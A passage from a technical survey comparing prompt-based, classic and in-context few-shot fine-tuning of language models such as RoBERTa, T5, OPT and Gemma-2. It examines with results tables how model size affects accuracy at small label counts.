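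|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB, a small task similar to MNLI | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

Using arbitrary words for the classes instead of meaningful ones removes nearly all of the benefit of prompting on CB, which has only 250 labels, but almost none of it on MNLI. The MNLI result is an average over a large dataset, where the model has plenty of labels from which to learn that "Maria" means contradiction, and the template or the existing word-prediction layer still helps. That average is therefore weak evidence of how much a prompt helps at 30 labels.

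For each number of labels, Le Scao and Rush plotted the best score that any of four runs had reached with that many labels or fewer. This favours unstable methods, so it may understate the advantage of prompts. They also set aside 50 to 500 labels per SuperGLUE task for development, far more than a real project with ten labels would have.

### The same models under both methods

The clearest evidence about the effect of model size comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with both methods on the same labels. Each gain in the table is the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller one's.

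| Total labels | MNLI, classic | MNLI, prompt | RTE, classic | RTE, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.3 | 5.3 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 8.4 | −0.9 | 5.5 |
| 30 | −0.2 | 9.2 | −1.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 4.6 |

Posing the task as a prompt mainly makes the larger model's advantage appear with far fewer labels. Under classic fine-tuning, the larger model has no advantage until about 100 labels. With a prompt, it does better from the start, and on MNLI its advantage barely changes between 30 and 500 labels. By 1,000 labels, the advantage on both tasks is larger under classic fine-tuning than with a prompt.

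The prompt may have changed the pattern simply by moving both models past the stage at which classic fine-tuning is stuck near chance. With 30 labels and a prompt, RoBERTa-large scored 62.8 on MNLI and RoBERTa-base scored 53.6. Interpolation between their classic scores at 100 and 500 labels suggests that they would have needed about 240 and 230 labels, respectively, to reach those scores with a new head. With 500 labels and a prompt, both models scored almost exactly what they scored with 1,000 labels and a new head. These rough estimates imply that the prompt was worth about the same number of labels to both models.

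With 30 labels, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one and had improved about twice as much. In Ni and Kao's tests with no labels, RoBERTa-large led RoBERTa-base by only 2.7 points on MNLI and trailed it by 2.1 on RTE. With 30 labels, RoBERTa-base had gained about 5.5 points on MNLI and 7.6 on RTE, while RoBERTa-large had gained 12.0 and 14.8. The comparison combines results from two papers, but both used Gao's templates for RoBERTa.

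Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, compared the same two models with 8 labels per class on SST-2, QNLI and MR, another set of film reviews. LM-BFF improved with size on all three, but classic fine-tuning did better with the smaller model on SST-2 and QNLI. The researchers suspect that the smaller model benefited from having fewer weights to update. That explanation looks weak, because larger models generally need a simpler change to learn a task. The smaller model's advantage may be little more than noise, since RoBERTa-large scored close to chance under classic fine-tuning, with 60.5 on SST-2 and 52.7 on QNLI.

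The paper's own method, EFL, also improved with size. It adds a sentence such as "This indicates positive user sentiment" to the review, and the model predicts whether the review implies it. The model first trains on MNLI and keeps the classification head from that task, so the few-shot stage doesn't have to start with random weights. These variants, all with RoBERTa-large and 8 labels per class, help separate the causes.

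| Method | SST-2 | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Classic fine-tuning | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| MNLI training, then classic fine-tuning | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Added sentence, no MNLI training | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Added sentence and MNLI training | 90.8 | 86.2 |

Putting the class into words did not help while the output layer was still random, and a lot of extra training on a related task did not help on its own. Combining the two, as EFL does, added about 26 to 30 points, which supports the idea that starting with a trained output layer matters. But EFL is few-shot only in its last stage, because it first trains on 392,000 labeled examples from MNLI.

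Ni and Kao's study of ELECTRA is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. They conclude that size matters a lot for prompts and little for classic fine-tuning. In ELECTRA's pre-training, a small network replaces some words in a text and the main network learns to detect the replacements. To classify a review, Ni and Kao insert "great" and then "terrible" into the template and choose the word to which the main network assigns the lower probability of being a replacement.

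| Model | SST-2, prompt | SST-2, classic | MR, prompt | MR, classic | MPQA, prompt | MPQA, classic | MNLI, prompt | MNLI, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 14M | 66.7 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 34.6 |
| Base, 110M | 81.0 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Large, 335M | 90.1 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 37.6 |

The table compares classic fine-tuning on 16 labels per class with prompting that uses no labels or training. On SST-2 and MR, classic fine-tuning gained about 20 points from the smallest model to the largest, almost as much as prompting did. The conclusion holds only for MNLI and MPQA (judging whether a short phrase is positive or negative), where the classic scores stay close to chance. From base to large on MR, classic fine-tuning gained 14.7 points while the prompt score fell slightly. Size can therefore help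 classic fine-tuning a great deal on an easy task with 16 labels per class.

### Size within a family and across families

Wang and colleagues found that when models were given prompts and 30 labels, the larger ones scored higher in each family tested. The scores are averages over six tasks.

| Family | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | not tried | 67.4 (110M) | 68.0 (336M) |
| RoBERTa | not tried | 73.7 (125M) | 77.6 (355M) |
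| T5 | 66.5 (60M) | 71.9 (220M) | 77.3 (770M) |

The gain from moving from a base to a large model ranges from almost nothing for BERT to 5.4 points for T5. RoBERTa-large matches T5-large with less than half the parameters, and RoBERTa-base beats BERT-large by almost 6 points with about a third as many. Choosing a better pre-trained model family can improve few-shot performance more than moving up a size within a weaker one.

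Gu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *PPT*, tested T5 at sizes up to 11 billion parameters. They trained all the model's weights on 32 labeled examples, had it answer with label words, and used another 32 labeled examples to choose the settings. RACE-m is a set of school reading exercises with four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| T5 model | SST-2 | RACE-m | BoolQ | RTE |
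|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.8 | 26.4 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Base | 74.6 | 27.2 | 61.9 | 56.1 |
| Large | 89.1 | 48.2 | 74.6 | 64.4 |
| XL | 89.6 | 55.0 | 77.2 | 62.3 |
| XXL | 91.4 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 64.1 |

Scores rise most between the base and large models. The two smallest models score close to chance on RACE-m, and on BoolQ they do no better than always giving the most common answer. Beyond the large model, scores keep improving with size on RACE-m and BoolQ but not on RTE.

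The same team's Chinese experiments show that using label words does not always produce a gain from model size. On CMNLI, a Chinese version of MNLI, the multilingual mT5 scored between 35.8 and 36.8 at its four smaller sizes and only 39.0 at the largest. Chance is about 33.

### Soft prompts and frozen models

Soft prompt tuning keeps the word-prediction layer and trains only the vectors in front of the text. Lester and colleagues found that, with ample labels, it did worse than training the whole model at smaller T5 sizes, but the gap narrowed as T5 grew and closed once models had billions of parameters. A plausible reason is that a frozen model can use only the abilities it already has, and a larger model has more of them.

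Gu and colleagues tested whether this carries over to few labels, using the 11-billion-parameter T5 and prompts of 100 vectors.

| Method | SST-2, 32 labels | SST-2, all labels | BoolQ, 32 labels | BoolQ, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training every weight | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 96.1 ± 0.2 | 80.8 ± 2.4 | 90.9 ± 0.6 |
| Soft prompt | 70.5 ± 15.5 | 96.8 ± 0.1 | 61.0 ± 5.3 | 89.4 ± 0.6 |

The methods score almost the same with all the labels, but with 32 labels the soft prompt is about 20 points behind on both tasks, and some of its SST-2 runs did no better than guessing. An 11-billion-parameter model is therefore not enough to make soft prompts work with few labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa-large and 30 labels, a soft prompt scored 75.7 on SST-2, lower than a written prompt with no training.

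The trouble seems to come from the starting values. The method adds no head, but it still has to learn 410,000 parameters that start out random. Starting them from the vectors of real words lowered the SST-2 score to between 57 and 59, even though earlier work had found this helpful in smaller models. Adding the written phrase "It was ___" raised the score to 87.6.

Gu and colleagues then trained the soft prompt on unlabelled text before using the 32 labels, for example by having the model pick out which sentence comes next in a document. This method, PPT, reached 93.5 on SST-2 with a standard deviation of only 0.3. For sentiment tasks, it had some extra help from a classifier trained on labelled Yelp reviews, which the team used to label the training sentences. A version trained only to choose the next sentence before using the 32 labels still scored 94.4, so the Yelp labels do not explain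 the improvement.

*Few-shot Unified Question Answering* (Bansal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) compared T5-base with T5-large on 16 question-answering datasets to measure how the gain from size depends on the starting point. The initialised prompts began as an average of prompts trained on related datasets. Each cell gives the larger model's lead in average score.

| Examples | Training every weight | Random soft prompt | Initialised soft prompt |
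|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 128 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

A good starting prompt helped T5-base more than T5-large, which narrowed the gap between them. With 16 examples, it raised T5-base from 38.7 to 45.3 and T5-large from 46.3 to 50.2. Although its lead was small, T5-large had not reached its limit. With 1,024 examples, it scored 58.1 with an initialised prompt and 69.7 when all its weights were trained.

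Making these prompts took more than a few labels, since each of the related datasets had more than 30,000 training examples. Bansal and colleagues also compared sizes with only one random seed. T5-large has 770 million parameters, fewer than the billions at which Lester and colleagues saw soft prompts catch up, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

### Does fine-tuning barely change the model?

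It is surprising that training hundreds of millions of weights on 32 reviews does not lead to severe overfitting. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suggest that a good prompt leaves the model with so little to learn that its behaviour stays almost linear in its weights. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for a class and $\theta_0$ stands for the pre-trained weights, one step of plain gradient descent on a training example $x'$ then changes the score for another text $x$ by

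$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\chi\,K(x, x'), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; \theta_0)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\chi$ measures how much the loss on $x'$ would change if its score changed. The kernel $K$ is large when the same weight changes would affect both texts in the same way. A negative label on "No reason to watch it" therefore lowers the positive score of similar reviews and has little effect on unrelated ones.

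If the kernel stays fixed, the trained model's score is its original score plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. With 32 reviews, that sum has only 32 weights for each class score, however many parameters the network has. This would explain why a larger model does not automatically overfit more.

The argument depends on the prompt. Malladi and colleagues consider networks of increasing width, meaning longer token vectors. They assume that a wider network fills the blank better and that an infinitely wide one makes no mistakes, so the value of $\chi$ before fine-tuning shrinks towards zero as width grows. With a random head it would not shrink, because even a perfect encoder would start with arbitrary answers. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that prompt-based fine-tuning follows the kernel formula. The theory assumes that larger models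 start out better and does not explain why.

They tested the idea on 14 tasks with RoBERTa-base and 16 or 64 labels per class. A kernel classifier, which never updates the network, consistently came close to prompt-based fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On 8 of these, the fine-tuned network also behaved roughly as the formula predicts, judged by thresholds they chose by hand. On SST-2 with 16 labels per class, the kernel scored 88.3 and fine-tuning 89.0. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the kernel scored 56.0 and fine-tuning 80.3.

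Malladi and colleagues blame the failures mainly on bad prompts. The TREC template adds only a colon, and the MNLI template puts the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which often makes no grammatical sense. But the results do not follow the theory closely. RoBERTa-base scored well above chance on MNLI and SNLI before training, yet the kernel did poorly on both. The kernel did well on RTE and QNLI, where the untrained model was near chance. If a high score before training made the kernel work, the pattern should have been reversed.

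The experiments also used only one model, so they do not test the theory's claim about width. If RoBERTa-large really learned twice as much as RoBERTa-base from 30 labels, a better starting point cannot fully explain its lead. A larger model might also have a more useful kernel, but Malladi and colleagues did not measure this.

### Tasks and words that defeat a prompt

Gao and colleagues expect prompts to work best on tasks with short inputs, few classes and a natural blank to fill. Entity recognition has no natural blank. Classifying a review takes one answer, but a 20-word sentence contains 210 possible spans, and any of them might be a name. A prompting method would have to check each span separately or label every word in turn, even though the labels of neighbouring words depend on each other. CLUES found that a simple version of such prompting scored close to random.

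Span extraction has a related problem. The answer to a SQuAD question can be any stretch of the passage, so no verbaliser can list the possible answers in advance. A generative model can write the answer, so it suits these tasks better than an encoder that fills a single blank.

Some classification tasks don't suit a prompt. On CoLA, with 16 labels per class, LM-BFF's prompt-based fine-tuning scored 9.3 and classic fine-tuning scored 33.9. Gao and colleagues point out that ungrammatical sentences are unlike the pre-training text. On TREC, prompt-based fine-tuning trailed classic fine-tuning by 4 points with a hand-written template but by less than 1 with a template generated by T5, so part of the loss came from the prompt rather than the task.

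The choice of words matters too, as Gao and colleagues found with RoBERTa-large on SST-2.

| Word for positive / negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 ± 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5 ± 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 ± 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 ± 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 ± 6.9 |
| Classic fine-tuning | 81.4 ± 3.8 |

Even with the label words reversed, prompting did no worse than adding a new classification head, because training can change the encoder until a good review produces "terrible". The researchers could not explain why "cat" worked better than "dog" as the positive word. The template can matter just as much. On SNLI, moving the blank from between the two sentences to the end lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 65.8.

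Le Scao and Rush found much smaller differences between prompts, usually within the variation between random seeds. They compared only sensible templates that Schick and Schütze had written, while Gao and colleagues included deliberately poor ones. Once a prompt makes sense, careful wording probably helps only a little, though BoolQ was an exception when labels were few.

A frozen model is less able to compensate for poorly chosen label words. In the soft-prompt experiments by Gu and colleagues, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 87.6 on SST-2 with "good" and "bad" as the label words, 76.3 with the two swapped, and 60.0 with "dog" and "cat".

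## Fine-tuning generative models on tens to thousands of examples

Fine-tuning a generative model also avoids a randomly initialized output head, and it works for tasks such as span extraction that don't reduce well to filling in a single blank. In most experiments of this kind, larger models score higher even with 16 to 32 examples, as Gu et al. and Bansal et al. found for T5. The gain from size can grow or shrink as labels are added, depending on the task and on whether the smaller model has learned how to answer at all.

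### Twelve tasks and four sizes of T5

In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 models with 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks. For each of the 192 combinations of model size, example count and task, they drew five samples of examples and tried eight combinations of settings on each, training 7,680 models in total. The example counts include the labels used to choose settings. With 32 examples, they trained on 24 and used the other 8 to choose the settings.

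The tasks come in four formats. Classification has a fixed set of labels. Extractive question answering supplies a passage that contains the answer, and multiple choice supplies candidate answers that change with each question. Closed-book question answering supplies only the question, so the model must answer from what it learned in pre-training. The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, a classification task, and a word-overlap score on TriviaQA, a closed-book task.

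| Examples | BoolQ, 77M | BoolQ, 250M | BoolQ, 800M | BoolQ, 3B | TriviaQA, 77M | TriviaQA, 250M | TriviaQA, 800M | TriviaQA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 76.5 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 26.2 |
| 128 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 27.3 |
| 512 | 58.3 | 71.2 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 18.7 | 27.5 |
| 2,048 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 25.2 |

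On BoolQ, larger models and more examples both improve scores. On TriviaQA, the largest model scores about five times as high as the smallest, but increasing the number of examples from 32 to 2,048 changes no model's score by more than a point.

To compare the two effects on every task, the team fitted a flat surface to each grid of scores:

$$y = \alpha_m x_m + \alpha_d x_d + b$$

Here $y$ is the score, $x_m$ numbers the model sizes from 1 to 4, and $x_d$ numbers the dataset sizes from 1 to 4. The relative importance of model size is then

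$$I_m = \frac{|\alpha_m|}{|\alpha_m| + |\alpha_d|}$$

On BoolQ, a step in size adds about 8.4 points and a step in examples adds about 4.4, so $I_m$ is 0.66. On TriviaQA, a step in size adds 7.1 points and a step in examples adds nothing, so $I_m$ is above 0.99. $I_m$ is between 0.4 and 0.7 on most of the other tasks, and at least 0.9 on all three closed-book tasks. The comparison is reasonably fair because each step multiplies the examples by 4 and the parameters by a little over 3.

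A flat surface has the same slope everywhere, so $I_m$ can't show whether model size matters more when examples are scarce, but the full grids can. The next table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over the 77-million-parameter one. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work.

| Tasks | 32 examples | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine tasks that are not closed-book | 21.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
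| SST-2 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 19.2 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.4 | 23.8 |
| Average of the three closed-book tasks | 15.7 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

The average gain from a larger model is already large with 32 examples, rises a little and then levels off, but individual tasks show opposite trends. On SST-2, which is easy, the gain shrinks as the small model catches up with more examples. On PIQA, the gain grows because every size scores between 52 and 56 with 32 examples, close to the chance level of 50, and only the two larger models ever get well above chance. The gain on a single task can probably grow as the larger model rises above chance and then shrink as the smaller one does too.

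Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found similar variety among tasks when they fine-tuned a single 8-billion-parameter model on 50 to 5,000 examples from each of 30 tasks. On some tasks accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while on others it barely moved until a much higher count and then rose sharply. Most curves flattened before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. A comparison of model sizes at one label count will therefore include tasks at different points on their learning curves.

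Larger models did not always score higher. With 32 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5 trailed the 800-million-parameter one by 4.5 points on RTE, 2.2 on SST-2 and 3.7 on HotpotQA, an extractive task. These gaps may be due to chance in tuning, since accuracy on 8 validation examples can take only nine values and so gives little guidance on which of eight settings is best.

The paper's title refers to the trade between model size and number of examples. Kirstain and colleagues conclude that the 800-million-parameter model with four times the examples is roughly competitive with the 3-billion-parameter one. Their results support this outside the closed-book tasks, with the smaller model scoring higher in 12 of 27 comparisons. On ARC-E, a set of school science questions, it scores 4 to 7 points lower in all three comparisons.

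### The same questions in different formats

Closed-book datasets might differ from the others in more than format, so the team also posed the same questions in three formats. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and kept only those whose answer is a name or similar entity.

| What T5 receives | 800M, 32 examples | 800M, 2,048 examples | 3B, 32 examples | 3B, 2,048 examples |
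|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 64.6 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| Question and candidate answers | 55.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| Question only | 9.6 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 17.5 |

For the 800-million-parameter model, training on 64 times as many examples adds 14.8 points to a score of 64.6 when the input contains the answer, and 2.2 points to a score of 9.6 when the input is only the question. Both gains are about 23%, so part of the difference in points reflects the lower starting score. But with the question alone, moving to the larger model at 32 examples raises the score by half, far more than the extra examples do.

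The team also ran the reverse test, removing the candidate answers from the input of three multiple-choice datasets but still scoring the model by which candidate it gave the highest probability. Extra examples then no longer helped much, but increasing model size still helped.

Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples can teach a model a strategy but not facts. Someone who has to choose the capital of Micronesia from Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir can rule out the first two and guess between the rest. A model can learn to eliminate options like this from other questions. Without the options, it has to know the answer already, and training on questions about other countries won't supply it. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with their explanation for the small benefit of extra data in the question-only version of Natural Questions, which they attribute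 to answers that appear in both the training and test sets.

### Decoders from 125 million to 30 billion parameters

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023). They used OPT, a family of decoders that Meta trained on the same data at every size. The team fine-tuned seven versions, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on as few as 16 examples in total and repeated each experiment with ten samples of examples. They added a question mark to the input and trained the model to continue with "Yes" or "No".

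With 16 examples, accuracy on RTE rose by about 8 points between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters and then stopped rising. On MNLI without its neutral class, accuracy rose by about 7 points over the same range, and the three larger models were between 5 and 10 points above the smallest. Accuracy on QQP showed no clear trend, but only 10 of the 70 runs beat always giving the most common answer, so the QQP results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

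Increasing model size helped more on unfamiliar text. The team tested the fine-tuned models on HANS to see whether they relied on shared words to decide if one sentence implies another. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" share every word, but neither implies the other. Among models trained on RTE, accuracy on HANS rose by only about 3 points up to 2.7 billion parameters, which is about where accuracy on RTE itself stopped improving. The three larger models scored 9 to 14 points above the smallest on HANS.

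*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning on a large dataset of people's choices in psychology experiments. On the paper's measure, the advantage of the larger models shrank to 0.014 and 0.026 on the same kind of experiment, but was still 0.104 and 0.172 on experiments outside the training data. A test set that resembles the training data can therefore greatly understate the benefit of model size.

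Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT on 16 RTE examples with a new random head. Scores were lower overall than with "Yes" and "No", but larger models still did clearly better. This seems to conflict with the tie between RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large at 30 labels. The size range may explain the difference, since the largest OPT model has 240 times as many parameters as the smallest, and RoBERTa-large has only about three times as many as RoBERTa-base. A random head may delay the benefit of size without removing it.

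All of these results have an important weakness because the team picked each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on a full evaluation set. A "16-example" model therefore also benefited from hundreds of other labels. This raises scores most for runs whose accuracy fluctuates during training. The team found the same effect of size in Pythia, another decoder family, but chose those checkpoints the same way.

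### Gemma-2 with 30 and with 150 examples

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, avoided that problem and compared two label counts directly. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which the best models of 2022 did poorly. One task is to decide whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. They kept 100 items per task for testing, which left about 150 for training on most tasks.

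The table gives average test accuracy. The last two columns compare the 27-billion-parameter model with the 2-billion-parameter one. "Combined" is the paper's own method, which fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain solved examples.

| Method and number of examples | 2B | 9B | 27B | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, 30 | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 35.3 | 49% |
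| In-context learning, 30 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 27.4 | 44% |
| Combined, 30 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 17.0 | 38% |
| Plain fine-tuning, about 150 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 21.9 | 44% |
| In-context learning, about 150 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 26.6 | 43% |
| Combined, about 150 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 | 14.3 | 44% |

Under plain fine-tuning, the gain from size is 35 points with 30 examples and 22 points with about 150. It shrinks because the extra examples add 23 points to the smallest model and only 10 to the largest. This 13-point drop is much bigger than the uncertainty of about 2 points in each score. The pattern is the reverse of classic fine-tuning on MNLI, where RoBERTa-large had no lead with 30 labels and a large one with 500.

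The benefit of model size changes much less with the number of examples when measured as the proportion of errors removed than when measured in points. The 27-billion-parameter model makes 49% fewer errors than the 2-billion-parameter one with 30 examples and 44% fewer with 150. Under the combined method, the gain in points shrinks with more examples, while the proportion of errors removed grows slightly. These results therefore support the claim that size matters more when labels are few if the gain is measured in points, but barely support it if the gain is measured as a proportion of errors.

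The size of the gain also depends on how badly the smallest model does. With 30 examples, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scores 10 points lower than the same model without fine-tuning but with some examples in its prompt. Its results by task suggest why. Under plain fine-tuning, its accuracy, averaged over the course of training, is below 50% on seven of the eight tasks that have only two possible answers. On one of them, Hyperbaton, it scores 1.4%, where guessing would give 50%, so it was probably writing something other than one of the two answers.

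The combined method raises the model's Hyperbaton score to 85.2%, so the model was able to do the task. Part of the 35-point gain therefore comes from larger models learning sooner what an answer should look like. This helps anyone with 30 labels, but it isn't the same as better reasoning. The 17-point gain under the combined method is probably closer to the difference in the models' abilities. Size may not explain all of that gain, because Google also pre-trained the larger Gemma-2 models on more text.

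### How the combined method works

Plain fine-tuning shows the model one problem at a time and trains it to write the answer. The combined method puts several solved problems before the new one, as in-context learning does, and then updates the weights. For the walking directions, the input might contain three sets of directions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and then a fourth. The loss is computed on the model's answers to all four. At test time, the model again receives solved examples from the training set before each new problem.

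The prompt shows the form of the answer from the start, so the model doesn't have to learn it from the labels during fine-tuning. The first solved example brings most of the benefit, and adding more than about five brings little or no further improvement. With very few labels, the method does about as well as in-context learning. It keeps improving as labels are added, while in-context learning mostly does not.

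The method helps small models most. With 30 examples, it scores 28 points higher than plain fine-tuning for the 2-billion-parameter model and 10 points higher for the 27-billion one. The 9-billion model trained this way scores 68.7, which is higher than the 27-billion model scores with either of the other two methods.

Bornschein and colleagues also found a way to choose settings without a separate validation set. They take the labelled examples in order. The model first predicts the answer to example $i$, having trained only on the examples before it, and then trains on example $i$ as well. With $N$ examples, the score for a combination of settings is

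$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, $y_i$ is the label and the term is 1 when they match. This is called prequential evaluation. Every label serves once as a test and then as training data, and one training run produces both the score and the finished model. The team ran it for 15 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, kept the best one for each task and measured its accuracy on the 100 test items.

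The idea is close to the minimum description length method that Perez and colleagues tested, which, with 32 labels, did no better than choosing at random. Here it seems to work, though more clearly with 150 labels than with 30. The team compared it with the best single combination of settings for all 23 tasks, which they picked using the test sets. Under plain fine-tuning, choosing settings prequentially for each task beat that combination by 2 to 3 points with 30 examples and by 4 to 10 with 150.

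The choice of settings doesn't explain the pattern across sizes. With one fixed combination of settings per model, the gain from size under plain fine-tuning is 34.7 points with 30 examples and 20.4 with 150. The training method may still matter. LoRA raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 52.8 to 59.1 with 30 examples, but only from 69.7 to 70.2 with 150. The team tried LoRA only at that size. If it helps the 2-billion-parameter model even more, the gain from size with 30 examples would be smaller under LoRA.

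The gain from model size is also much smaller on easier tasks. On 11 classification tasks with at most 100 examples each, plain fine-tuning scored 77.7 at 2 billion parameters, 81.2 at 9 billion and 82.6 at 27 billion, a gain of 5 points. The combined method reduces that gain to 2 points. The smallest model already scores 78, which leaves little room for gains as large as those on BIG-Bench Hard.

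### Small trained models against large untrained ones

Many studies ask a more practical question, which is whether a small model with some labels can replace a large one without training. The answer is often yes, but this says little about the gain from size, because the two models differ in training as well. The Gemma-2 results show how the two effects mix. With about 150 examples, the 2-billion model scores 67.5 after combined training, and the 27-billion model scores 64.2 with examples in its prompt and no training. The small model's lead is the sum of two parts:

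$$67.5 - 64.2 = \underbrace{(81.8 - 64.2)}_{\text{training: } +17.6} + \underbrace{(67.5 - 81.8)}_{\text{smaller size: } -14.3}$$

Larger model size adds 14 points here, but training the small model makes up for the difference. The two scores on the left could therefore mislead a reader who saw only them into thinking that the smaller model was better.

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova tested how many labels a small model needs to match a large general one. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on increasingly large samples of eight datasets and compared them with general models such as Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the number of labels at which the best fine-tuned model overtook the best general one.

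| Dataset | Classes | General model with no examples | General model with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| TREC | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| SNIPS, requests to a voice assistant | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| DBPedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 40 | 50 |

The paper's main figure is 100 labels on average, but the counts in this table range from 30 to 9,000, with medians of about 200 and 340. Tasks with two classes need far more labels than tasks with many classes. Because the counts are based on average performance, a user would typically need two to three times as many labels to be fairly sure that a particular run of the small model would do better. On some datasets, even the full training set was not enough.

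Pecher and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not consistently better or steadier. This conclusion applies mainly to the general models, which come from different families. The small general model, Flan-T5 base, often matched or beat models with 7 billion parameters or more. It did especially well on SST-2 and AG News, and the paper suggests that some models may already have been trained on the test datasets. If so, prior exposure could outweigh a large difference in size.

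For classic fine-tuning, the paper reports that RoBERTa, the larger model, beat BERT except with fewer than about 20 to 100 labels, where BERT did better. It also reports that the larger fine-tuned model varies more with few labels. Neither finding is much evidence about the effect of size, because RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and BERT-base (110 million) differ much more in pre-training than in size.

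*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026), a political-science study, compares models that differ in even more ways. The task is to sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. Five of the nine models are listed below, all tested on the same 2,000 reports.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the task? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | 110M | Yes | 79.7 |
| ConflLlama | 8B | Yes | 72.9 |
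| Gemini 3 Flash | Not disclosed | No | 65.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | No | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | No | 31.3 |

The smallest model ranks first in the table, but differences in training, rather than size, could explain most of the pattern. The fine-tuned models learned from 170,623 labelled attacks, while the others saw only a list of the nine attack types. ConfliBERT had also been pre-trained on text about armed conflict. The two Llama models give the most useful comparison because they have the same number of parameters, and the fine-tuned one scores 42 points higher.

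Kirstain and colleagues also compare their fine-tuned 800-million-parameter T5 with published in-context results for GPT-3. On BoolQ, T5 scored 65.0 with 32 examples and 77.0 with 128, while GPT-3 scored 77.5. They conclude that adding 96 examples helps about as much as multiplying the parameters by 200. But their 3-billion-parameter T5 reached 76.5 with the original 32 examples, so with fine-tuning, a model less than four times as large gave nearly the same gain. The factor of 200 reflects GPT-3's weakness on this task without fine-tuning as much as the value of the extra labels. On TriviaQA, adding examples did not help, and GPT-3 led 71.2 to 12.1.

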